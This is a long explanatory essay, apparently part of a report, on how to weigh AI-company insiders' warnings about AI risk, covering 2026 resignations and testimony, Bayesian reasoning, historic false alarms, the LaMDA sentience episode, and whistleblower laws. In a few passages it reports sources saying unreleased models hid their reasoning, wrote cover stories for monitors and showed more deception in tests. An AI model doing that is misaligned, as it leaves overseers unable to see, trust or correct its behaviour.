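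The forecast that attracted the most attention came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives express more fear in private than in public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, observed that earlier resignations had carried similar warnings, but that important staff still at the company endorsed this one.

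Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that he also said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on the way to one. Samuel Marks, who leads related work at the company, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

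These statements contain both a forecast and a claim about what AI developers believe. The replies from Hubinger and Marks are good evidence for the claim about belief. An anonymous survey of staff could test it further and check whether concern really rises with seniority. The replies are much weaker evidence for the forecast, because colleagues who read the same papers and talk to each other may share a mistake. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but still thought members of Congress should know about them, because the people giving them see models that nobody outside the companies has used.

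Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is the most useful to an official because it does not depend on any estimate of the chance of extinction. An official can ask the company for its plan, and independent experts can judge whether it would work.

Coxon testified to the New York City Council on 5 October with Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. He said that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, which could end in extinction. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that he also told the council nobody yet knows how to control any AI system. This is too strong if taken literally, since companies control most of their systems well enough to sell them. The narrower claim that nobody can guarantee control fits the incidents of 2026 much better. Coxon thought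 a "kill switch", which the council was considering, might help for a while, but that frontier development needed to slow down.

Witnesses from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath. Council Speaker Julie Menin asked about the danger of a catastrophe and concluded from their answers that none of the four companies could quantify it, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). The council therefore had Coxon's estimate but no company figure to compare it with.

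The broadest warning appeared on 24 November, when *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale, which the companies had found difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy whoever was monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed that anyone could release these models safely, and some wanted companies to stop training new ones altogether. Several said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

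The claims about hidden reasoning are specific enough to check in principle, but the sources did not name a model, describe how a test was designed or say in how many runs the behaviour occurred. A regulator would first have to ask for those details. People described as "familiar with the debates" may also have heard about the results without seeing them.

These claims have some independent support. The three dismissed researchers had raised the same worry about monitoring under their own names in October. OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, and its head of safety systems reportedly said the model had done poorly in alignment tests and shown more deception. Anthropic had by then used an unreleased model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem, which supports the claim that the companies hold more powerful models than they sell.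 None of this establishes that the newest models cannot be controlled.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In the replies Mills reports, neither company denied that the tests had gone as the sources described.

### Insiders who disagree, and what companies say themselves

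Some insiders think the warnings are mistaken or harmful. Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, criticised the Right to Warn letter in 2024. He worried that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they expected them to go public later. Safety staff would then learn less and have less influence. OpenAI's research leaders made a related point in October 2026 when they wrote that the company could not do its work without a high degree of trust. The objection is serious, but it applies mainly to disclosing confidential details and much less to an employee criticising a company in general terms.

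Others accept that the problem is real but expect to solve it. Mills reports that some people involved in the internal debates believe companies will find ways to control the most advanced models. She doesn't say how many, and nobody else has published a figure. Contented employees have no reason to resign publicly or call a journalist, so we hear much more from insiders who are alarmed. Employees also have a financial interest in believing their company will succeed, particularly if they own shares in it.

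Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, knows the AI companies well because he sells them chips, though he is not an insider in the sense used here. He has said that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe, and that developers would face enormous liability for any damage. But he regards the fears as a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. His argument relies on courts and customers punishing carelessness after harm occurs, and the threat of such punishment deters a company only from harms that leave someone able to sue.

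AI companies and their leaders have warned of extreme risks from AI for years. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. The prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering lists existential risks to humanity among its risk factors. Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, so it is weaker evidence of what the directors believe than Amodei's estimate.

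When Coxon said that AI could kill everyone, he was repeating in stronger language what the head of his own company had signed three years earlier. He added the claim that people inside the companies meant it. Critics have long suspected that such talk is marketing, but a researcher who resigns is harder to suspect of that than a chief executive.

Readers can also compare a company's public statements with what it asks of legislators. In autumn 2026, it became public that Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft federal AI bill. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin objects that under the draft only the Commerce Secretary could seek an order to stop the training of a dangerous model, that a single court would decide, and that the order would expire after 45 days. He finds this hard to reconcile with Amodei's estimate of the danger, though he understands why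 a company that has quarrelled with the Trump administration would not want to give it broad discretion.

### Which warnings changed something

Events that followed a warning are easy to find, but showing that the warning caused them is much harder. The table covers all the warnings described above except the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

| Warning | Main kind of claim | What followed | Did the warning cause it? |
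|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024 | Checkable fact | OpenAI withdrew the terms | Almost certainly, with the help of published documents |
| Aschenbrenner's memo, 2023 | Checkable fact | A former head of the US National Security Agency joined OpenAI's board in June 2024 | No evidence of a link |
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | Conduct | OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy; California passed SB 53 | Perhaps in part |
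| Saunders's testimony, September 2024 | All three | A senator introduced a federal whistleblower bill in May 2025 | Perhaps in part |
| Resignations of February 2026 | Conduct | Press coverage | Yes, but no further effect is known |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Forecast | City council hearing; Amodei's essay on slowing down | Partly for the hearing; unclear for the essay |
| Three dismissed researchers, October 2026 | Checkable fact and conduct | OpenAI restated its commitment to outside assessors | Yes for the statement, but the commitment was older |
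| Robinson, October 2026 | Conduct | OpenAI listed its safety measures | Yes for the reply, but no new measure is known |
| Report of 24 November 2026 | All three | Two members of Congress called for action | Yes for the calls |
| Zarkesh, November 2026 | Conduct | No change known by early December | – |

The clearest success was the exposure of OpenAI's exit agreements. Documents established the terms, Altman accepted that they were wrong before OpenAI withdrew them, and no other event explains the timing of the withdrawal. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reported a further effect in 2025. It found that OpenAI was the only company it graded that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that OpenAI had done so only after press reports about its non-disparagement terms. Those reports preceded the Right to Warn letter, so OpenAI had already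 met much of the letter's first demand when the signatories made it.

The remedies differed greatly in size, so these cases don't establish that facts produce changes and forecasts don't. Releasing former staff from a promise took some letters and cost OpenAI almost nothing, whereas Coxon wanted the whole industry to slow down, at a cost of many billions of dollars. Specific claims also did not always lead to change. Saunders's claim about stolen models was as exact as any on the list, but no public change at OpenAI can be traced to it. He described a past weakness, so the company could say the problem was behind it, and the senators had no inspectors to send to check.

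The draft bill is a second case in which a document seems to have had an effect. After critics attacked the text online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that limits the powers of American states. Wiblin thinks this kind of pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort involved, because many employees want to do the right thing and companies fear losing them. His assessment warrants some caution because he is campaigning for more such pressure. By his own account, the promised changes did not address the main issue of who may halt a dangerous project.

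Forecasts have attracted more attention. Coxon testified 27 days after he resigned, and *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) quotes a statement in which Menin credited whistleblowers with revealing the dangers of AI. She gave them too much credit for that year's events, since Hugging Face, the companies and outside researchers had revealed most of the break-ins. Chen writes that the hearing followed a string of such incidents. Those incidents gave the council a reason to meet, and Coxon probably shaped what it discussed. One of the council's bills would give whistleblowers a share of any penalties recovered from AI companies.

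Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared four days after Coxon resigned, two months after the letter of almost the same name, and after the Hugging Face attack. The resignation may have influenced the essay, but a long essay that committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators was probably under way before Coxon left. At most, the dates suggest that several pressures were pushing Anthropic's leaders in the same direction.

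Robinson's essay could not have prompted OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, because it came out five days after the cancellation. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* makes clear that when the three researchers urged OpenAI to admit outside safety monitors, they were asking it to keep a promise it had already made. Anthropic's shares fell below their original sale price for the first time on 24 November, the day of the report on unreleased models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* mentions both without claiming a connection, and the shares could have fallen for other reasons.

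In response to the same report, Representative Greg Casar said that the public should hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the following year. Such statements can lead to an investigation, but politicians risk nothing by making them. A legislator who wanted to go further could ask the companies for the test results the sources described.

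A warning can affect other employees. Wang wrote that the dismissals showed everyone still at OpenAI that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Even if that is true, staff who cannot see the evidence may reach the same conclusion as Wang and keep quiet, and the company would then hear about fewer problems. Nobody has measured whether this has happened.

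The public record also leaves out most of the warnings that worked. If an engineer reports a fault and a manager fixes it promptly, neither has reason to tell a newspaper. People generally go public after an internal warning has failed, or because they expect it to fail, so a list of public warnings makes companies look less responsive than they are. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare public example of a warning that worked. OpenAI's own tests gave a bad result, and the people who received it had the authority to stop the release and did so.

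## How to weigh an insider's warning

People who receive a warning have to decide how far to believe it before anyone can know whether it was right. Seven questions help:

1. What could the person see?
2. How specific is the claim?
3. Can anyone check it?
4. What did speaking cost the person?
5. What does the person stand to gain?
6. Do others with independent access agree?
7. How have the person's earlier claims turned out?

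### How each answer can mislead

Staff at AI companies work with new models weeks before the public gets them and see early training data on future models months ahead, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But their warnings may go beyond what they have seen or know well. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, accepts the researcher Jacob Coxon's account of what AI developers believe. He sees much less reason to trust them on matters outside their technical field, such as how a war between people and machines would go. Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, so his fear of what the pressure to win would lead to was an inference.

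Seniority is a poor guide to how much an insider can see. Merrell Williams, who exposed the tobacco industry's secrets, was a paralegal with access to the right documents. Insiders can also be too close to a subject to judge it well. Axios describes a typical Anthropic employee who spends all day watching AI improve and the evening discussing it with others who feel the same way.

A specific claim gives the recipient something to investigate, but many public warnings contain few specifics. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* made this complaint about the Right to Warn letter of June 2024. It found only one specific allegation in the accompanying newspaper interview. Daniel Kokotajlo said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at first, but later told The New York Times that it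 had tried out an early version of GPT-4 in Bing before its joint safety board with OpenAI had reviewed the test. This case suggests that a company's denial is a poor reason to stop investigating a claim.

The signatories said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving more detail. This is a fair defence of a public letter, but it does not explain why they said so little about what safe development would look like. Platformer also criticised that gap, which the signatories could have filled without revealing secrets. An official who finds a letter vague can invite the signatories to a confidential meeting, where a lack of detail would be more telling.

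Detail can also make a claim too persuasive. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a simpler version of it, even though adding details can never make a story more likely. A memo full of dates, model names and percentages may still come from someone who misread the test results.

When a claim can be checked, it makes sense to start with the easiest part, such as whether a particular test took place on the date given. If it did, the insider probably had the access they claimed, but they may still have misinterpreted the result. A claim may also be impossible to check only because the company holds all the evidence. An official who ignores every such claim gives companies a reason to keep their records secret.

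Someone who gives up money or a career to speak probably believes what they are saying. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. But a sincere person can still be mistaken. A small sacrifice is also weak evidence against a warning, since an anonymous source may have a family to support, while a colleague who resigns publicly may have more savings.

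An insider who gives a warning may gain attention, a job with a campaign group or, under some laws, a share of the penalties collected. Such motives are a reason to check the claim more carefully, but they can also prompt true reports, as rewards did with health care fraud. Colleagues who contradict a warning can have motives too, especially if they own shares in the company.

Agreement is most valuable when it comes from people who examined different evidence. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger supported Coxon, but Hubinger was a recent colleague and may have drawn on the same results. An outside evaluator's agreement would add more, unless the company chose which tests the evaluator could run. Disagreement needs the same care, because a colleague on another team can truthfully say they saw nothing wrong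 even if the warning is correct.

Most insiders have never issued a public warning, so there may be no record to judge them by. Even when there is a record, a warning that prevented harm can look like a mistake because the harm never happened. Accuracy also doesn't transfer easily between subjects. An engineer who was right about weak passwords, for example, may have no special knowledge of biological weapons.

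### What a warning does to the odds

Bayes' rule is a formula for how far new evidence should change an estimate. Suppose an official thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that an AI project is dangerous, and that an insider has a 60 per cent chance of warning if the project is dangerous and a 10 per cent chance if it is not.

Imagine 1,000 such projects. Twenty are dangerous, and insiders warn about 12 of them. The other 980 are safe, but insiders warn about 98 of those as well. A warning is therefore correct in 12 cases out of 110, or about 11 per cent:

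$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.6}{0.02 \times 0.6 + 0.98 \times 0.1} \approx 0.11$$

In the earlier two-period example, holding a system back was better when the chance of danger exceeded 5.3 per cent for a permanent harm and 50 per cent for a reversible one. At 2 per cent, the company should deploy in both cases. If a warning raises the chance to 11 per cent, the company should wait if the harm would be permanent, even though almost nine in ten such warnings are false alarms. It should still deploy if the harm would be reversible.

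The strength of the warning depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is six here. If the false alarm rate doubles to 20 per cent, the ratio falls to three and the official's estimate rises to only 5.8 per cent, barely enough to justify waiting. If the rate is above about 22 per cent, the warning changes neither decision. When the harm is reversible, a single warning would justify waiting only if the rate were about 1 per cent or lower.

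Nobody has measured these rates for AI companies. The seven questions are a way to estimate them for a particular person. For example, if someone would have warned regardless of the evidence, the ratio is close to one and the warning means little.

The starting estimate matters just as much. The same warning raises an estimate from 0.5 to 2.9 per cent, or from 10 to 40 per cent. An official who started at 0.5 per cent would still let the project go ahead, while one who started at 10 per cent already had reason to stop it if the harm would be permanent. Neither official would change their decision, even though both took the warning seriously.

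Several warnings can be much stronger evidence than one if they are independent. Each independent warning multiplies the odds of danger by six, so two raise the official's estimate from 2 to 42 per cent, three raise it to 82 per cent, and ten make the danger almost certain. But if ten employees have read the same test report and discussed it, so that either all of them warn or none does, their ten warnings are worth the same as one, and the estimate stays at 11 per cent. Most real groups fall between these two cases. An investigator can find out roughly where by interviewing people separately and asking what each of them saw before hearing anyone else's opinion.

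The people who speak out are also not typical of those who could. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and each has a one in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 63 per cent. Even if a real danger were certain to prompt a warning, hearing from one person would raise the estimated probability of danger only from 2 to about 3 per cent. A warning from a single employee at a large company is therefore weak evidence unless that employee can support it. Knowing what share of the people with the same access agree would be much more informative, and an anonymous survey could establish it.

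The absence of a warning is also evidence, and in the original example it should lower the estimate from 2 to 0.9 per cent. But if fear of dismissal makes people a third as likely to speak, whether or not the danger is real, silence lowers the estimate only to 1.7 per cent. A company that punishes people for speaking therefore makes its employees' silence less reassuring, though a warning from them would be as strong evidence as before.

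### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In autumn 2021 Blake Lemoine, a senior engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began talking to LaMDA, the company's system for building chatbots, to test it for hate speech (BigDATAwire's *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (2022)). He came to believe that it was sentient, and grew more concerned when it produced statements about its rights and personhood. Google put him on leave on 6 June 2022 for discussing the system with outsiders, according to Fox Business' *Google fires employee, a Christian mystic*. The Washington Post published his claim five days later in Tiku's *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (2022). Google fired him in July.

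Google said it had reviewed Lemoine's concerns at length and found them wholly unfounded. Other specialists also rejected his claim that his chatbot had become sentient. Kahn (2022) wrote in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong.

Lemoine would have done well on several of the seven questions. He had months of access to a system that few outsiders had used, he published a long conversation as evidence, and he lost his job for speaking. His mistake was inferring sentience from what LaMDA said. Google had trained LaMDA on a large amount of human dialogue, in which people often talk about their fears and rights, so it could be expected to produce similar statements whether or not it felt anything. Evidence that is equally likely either way should not change an estimate.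 Lemoine's questions weakened the evidence further, because in the published conversation he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient.

Lemoine needed a test to distinguish a sentient system from one that imitates people. No such test is generally accepted, so more access would not have solved this problem. The same problem can arise with warnings of danger. If an employee is alarmed because a model wrote about escaping, an investigator should ask whether a harmless model would have written the same thing given the same prompt.

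Many other people have since become convinced that chatbots are conscious, according to a note in Prater (2022), *Google’s AI chatbot*. If they too formed this belief by reading fluent statements about feelings, their number adds little to Lemoine's evidence.

Prater reports that Lemoine also called the system racist and biased. Bias was close to what Google had asked him to look for, and colleagues could test the claim by running the same prompts. Someone who dismissed everything he said about the system because of his claim that it was sentient might have missed a real fault.

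### The record of false alarms

Critics of precaution often argue that it leads governments to regulate dangers that do not exist. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and compiled 88 cases that someone had called needless regulation.

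For a case to count as a "regulatory false positive", the authorities had to have taken measures against a suspected risk. Later evidence also had to give at least "high confidence", meaning a probability of 67 per cent or more, that the suspected risk was not real. Hansen and Tickner checked each case against reviews by international scientific bodies. Where there were none, they used national reviews, and failing those, journal articles. The list in their chapter gives these totals:

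| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody regulated in response to the alarm | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
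| False positive | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Critics were wrong to call many of these cases false alarms. One 1994 book even dismissed the danger to the ozone layer, seven years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

The four false warnings among the 88 cases cannot show how often warnings in general are wrong, because the sample consists of cases that attracted complaints. The definition also leaves out false alarms that governments ignored. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and lowered vaccination rates in the United Kingdom, but it does not count because no authority restricted the vaccine. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, the total would rise to 15, and some of the 32 unsettled cases could raise it further.

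The sorting also required judgement. For example, Hansen and Tickner class the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, while the US Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort some cases differently. The count is not enough to support their broader conclusion that fear of false positives is misplaced. That conclusion also does not fully answer critics such as Sunstein, who object that people lose benefits when governments regulate, even if the risk is real.

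The swine flu case shows the harm a false alarm can do. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, and the outbreak fitted three popular theories about when epidemics occur. President Gerald Ford asked a group of experts for advice, and they voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the authorities suspended the programme, after 107 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The epidemic never came. The programme cost more than $100 million, and the government paid another $83 million in compensation.

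The experts' unanimity was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they relied on much the same theories. Before they met, a member of an official advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. Storing the vaccine would have preserved option value, though if the epidemic had arrived, people might have died waiting to be vaccinated. Hansen and Tickner do not think Ford's decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people a pandemic like the one in 1918 could have killed.

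A false alarm does less harm when people have alternatives. In 1977 American regulators required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that it does not have this effect in humans. Meanwhile, the scare had encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners.

False alarms can also make people ignore the next warning. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes in the United States killed more people in areas with a history of more false alarms. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings at the time were false, but forecasters kept issuing warnings because taking shelter unnecessarily does little harm compared with being caught in the open.

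In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model as too dangerous, but later released it with no serious consequences (The Straits Times, *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*). The precaution worked as a precaution should. OpenAI released the model in stages over nine months while it watched for misuse, and reversed its decision after learning that the danger was small.

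In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) compares the alarm of autumn 2026 with a letter of March 2023 in which Elon Musk and others called for a pause in developing more powerful AI. Whether the years without a catastrophe since then count against such warnings depends on what people predicted. Someone who put the risk at 10 per cent over a decade, spread evenly, would have expected about a 96 per cent chance of no catastrophe in the first three and a half years, so those years are almost no evidence against that forecast. They would be strong evidence against a forecast that catastrophe was nearly certain by 2025.

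### Warnings as marketing

Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that talk of extinction helps to sell AI. Investors who have put enormous sums into the companies need to believe that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, and a warning that it could end civilisation implies that it is. He accepts that the risks may be real, but says a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whatever the speaker intends. The Straits Times adds that, according to research going back to the 1940s, admitting an argument's weaknesses makes sceptical audiences more likely to accept it.

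Others think the warnings do harm. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that fantasies of extinction distract people from the damage AI is already doing. Marcus believes a decade of such talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors respond to each new alarm with more money.

The fullest reply is Alexander (2026), *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. It cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. This is good evidence that people with no commercial interest in AI are worried too. But most respondents had no access to unreleased models, and researchers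 who care about the subject may have been more likely to answer. Alexander also counts the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as independent of the big companies, though Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak about the dangers.

Alexander also points out that Dario Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said he hoped organisations developing AI could be made to cooperate on safety. He evidently did not invent these fears to attract investors to Anthropic, though they may help the company do so now.

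A warning that helps sell a product can still be true, but it is weaker evidence because the seller might give it even if there were no danger. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a chief executive would warn of catastrophe if the danger were real, and a 50 per cent chance if it were not. The warning would then raise an estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 2 per cent to only 2.4 per cent.

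The objection is much weaker against a researcher who resigns before receiving any shares, and weaker still against a test result that the company tried to keep secret. It also gives an insider a reason to consider who should hear the warning, because a confidential report to a regulator does not impress investors or draw press coverage away from other harms.

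## How to raise a warning, and what the law protects

Insiders often have to give the same warning more than once. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Half of them first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83 per cent made their last report to someone outside it. At least 67 per cent made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing.

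Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, so the sample is biased towards famous people whose warnings succeeded. It leaves out employees who gave up and those whose managers quietly fixed the problem. It therefore probably exaggerates how often people end up going outside their organisation, although other research has found the same tendency.

Most of the wrongdoing in these cases was continuous and typically lasted about three years, so a report after several months could still stop much of it. An AI danger that becomes irreversible early might not allow that much time. An insider who expects to need a second recipient for the warning can save weeks by preparing for one from the start.

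### Records and legal advice

The first step is to write down what happened while it is fresh. In their guide to European whistleblower law for people who work on AI, Koivula and Koch recommend a dated timeline that focuses on facts rather than opinions and includes any attempts to fix the problem internally. For a dangerous test result, useful facts include the test's name, the model version, who else saw the result and where the company stores it.

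Copying documents is riskier than taking notes. Koivula and Koch write that photographing a screen with a personal phone is generally safer than taking a screenshot on a work computer, which the employer may monitor. But even a photograph that is hard to detect may break the employee's contract, and the company may ask to inspect the phone, as OpenAI did with the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026. It is better to consult a lawyer before copying anything. Copying may also be unnecessary, since an investigator who can demand documents may only need to know which ones to ask for.

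The lawyer should represent the insider, since a company's lawyers owe their duty to the company. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people share a trade secret in confidence with a lawyer or a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The lawyer will need to see the employment contract and any exit papers, and to know where the insider works, because protection varies widely by location.

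Insiders who are not yet sure that anything is wrong can put anonymous questions to experts through the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, without revealing confidential information. Psst stores encrypted written accounts of concerns and can wait to contact the writer until someone else raises a similar one. Accounts that two people wrote before hearing from each other are also more independent evidence.

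### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. California's general law, for example, protects employees who tell a government agency or a manager about something they reasonably believe to be illegal. But a company might break no law by building a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or by testing it without monitoring. The Right to Warn letter argued in 2024 that, because of this gap, ordinary protections did little for its signatories.

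In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an OpenAI employee who saw the danger of the attack on Hugging Face beforehand and told a government body. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that person, because American federal law has no general whistleblower protection for employees of private companies, and most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct.

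Legislators can close this gap by protecting warnings about serious dangers even when no law has been broken. They can also impose safety duties on companies, so that someone who reports dangerous conduct is more likely to be reporting a violation. California has done some of both.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a qualifying concern to any of these recipients:

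- the state's Attorney General
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

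This definition fits AI-assisted biological attacks and systems that escape and copy themselves, but it fits other routes to permanent harm poorly. Growing dependence on AI involves no single incident, and a coup in which people direct the AI systems might not count either. The attack on Hugging Face was the right kind of event, but it caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so an employee who had warned of it would have needed good reason to expect something much worse.

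The most common criticism of SB 53 is that it covers too few people. Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include deaths from a loss of control and harm from stolen model weights. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a court might read this definition broadly enough to include everyone who works on information security, or narrowly enough to include only part of the safety team. An engineer who runs the computers used for training might see that someone has switched off the monitoring systems but not know whether the act would protect them for reporting it.

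Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection under the act, even though companies rely on them for safety tests. Amendments to the bill removed contractors, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late changes that narrowed who qualifies. The act's definition of who qualifies does not mention former employees, who have given many of the public warnings about AI.

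One argument for a narrow definition, which LawAI notes, is that people responsible for safety incidents are likely to make better-informed reports. Officials may therefore need to check other people's reports more carefully, but it seems wrong to let a company punish someone for reporting because they knew less.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee, including those outside the covered group, who reports a violation of these duties to the government. If a company commits in its framework to monitoring every test of hacking ability, an engineer who finds the monitors switched off can report the violation without estimating how many people might die.

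An employee who sues for retaliation under SB 53 has to show that reporting was probably a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report. This helps employees because companies rarely admit to retaliation and hold most of the records. A court can also order a temporary remedy, such as reinstatement, before the case ends. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which LawAI considers too small to deter a large company, although a successful lawsuit could cost the company more.

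### Illinois and New York

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of SB 53, including the phrase "covered employee". However, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act protects any employee who in good faith reports a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. The conduct doesn't have to be illegal or threaten a minimum number of deaths. The employee can report to a government agency, a supervisor or a board member.

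The new AI act adds a clause to the Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation against anyone who in good faith discloses a violation of the state's AI safety rules. The clause does not specify a recipient, so it might protect an employee who goes to a newspaper, but a court would have to decide. The AI act itself gives employees no right to sue, so they would probably have to rely on the Whistleblower Act.

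New York's protection is also broad. Section 740 of its Labor Law covers current and former employees and individual contractors who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, unless the danger is imminent and serious. According to LawAI, a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough.

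Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only state whose law protects warnings about more than legal violations, but Illinois law does too. Neither law is likely to help an engineer who lives and works in San Francisco, so California's narrower definition matters more for much of the industry.

### The European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, protects people who report breaches of EU law. Koivula and Koch explain that it covers employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. People who report are protected if they reasonably believed the information was true, even if an investigation finds no breach. If they are treated badly after reporting, the employer has to show that it acted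 for another reason.

This protection was due to extend explicitly to breaches of the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026. It would then cover an employee who reported, for example, that a company was failing to secure a model that posed a systemic risk. But like most American laws, the Directive protects only reports that concern a breach. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the Directive covers risks that come only from internal deployment. Each country also has its own version of the Directive, and the European Commission has found weaknesses in several.

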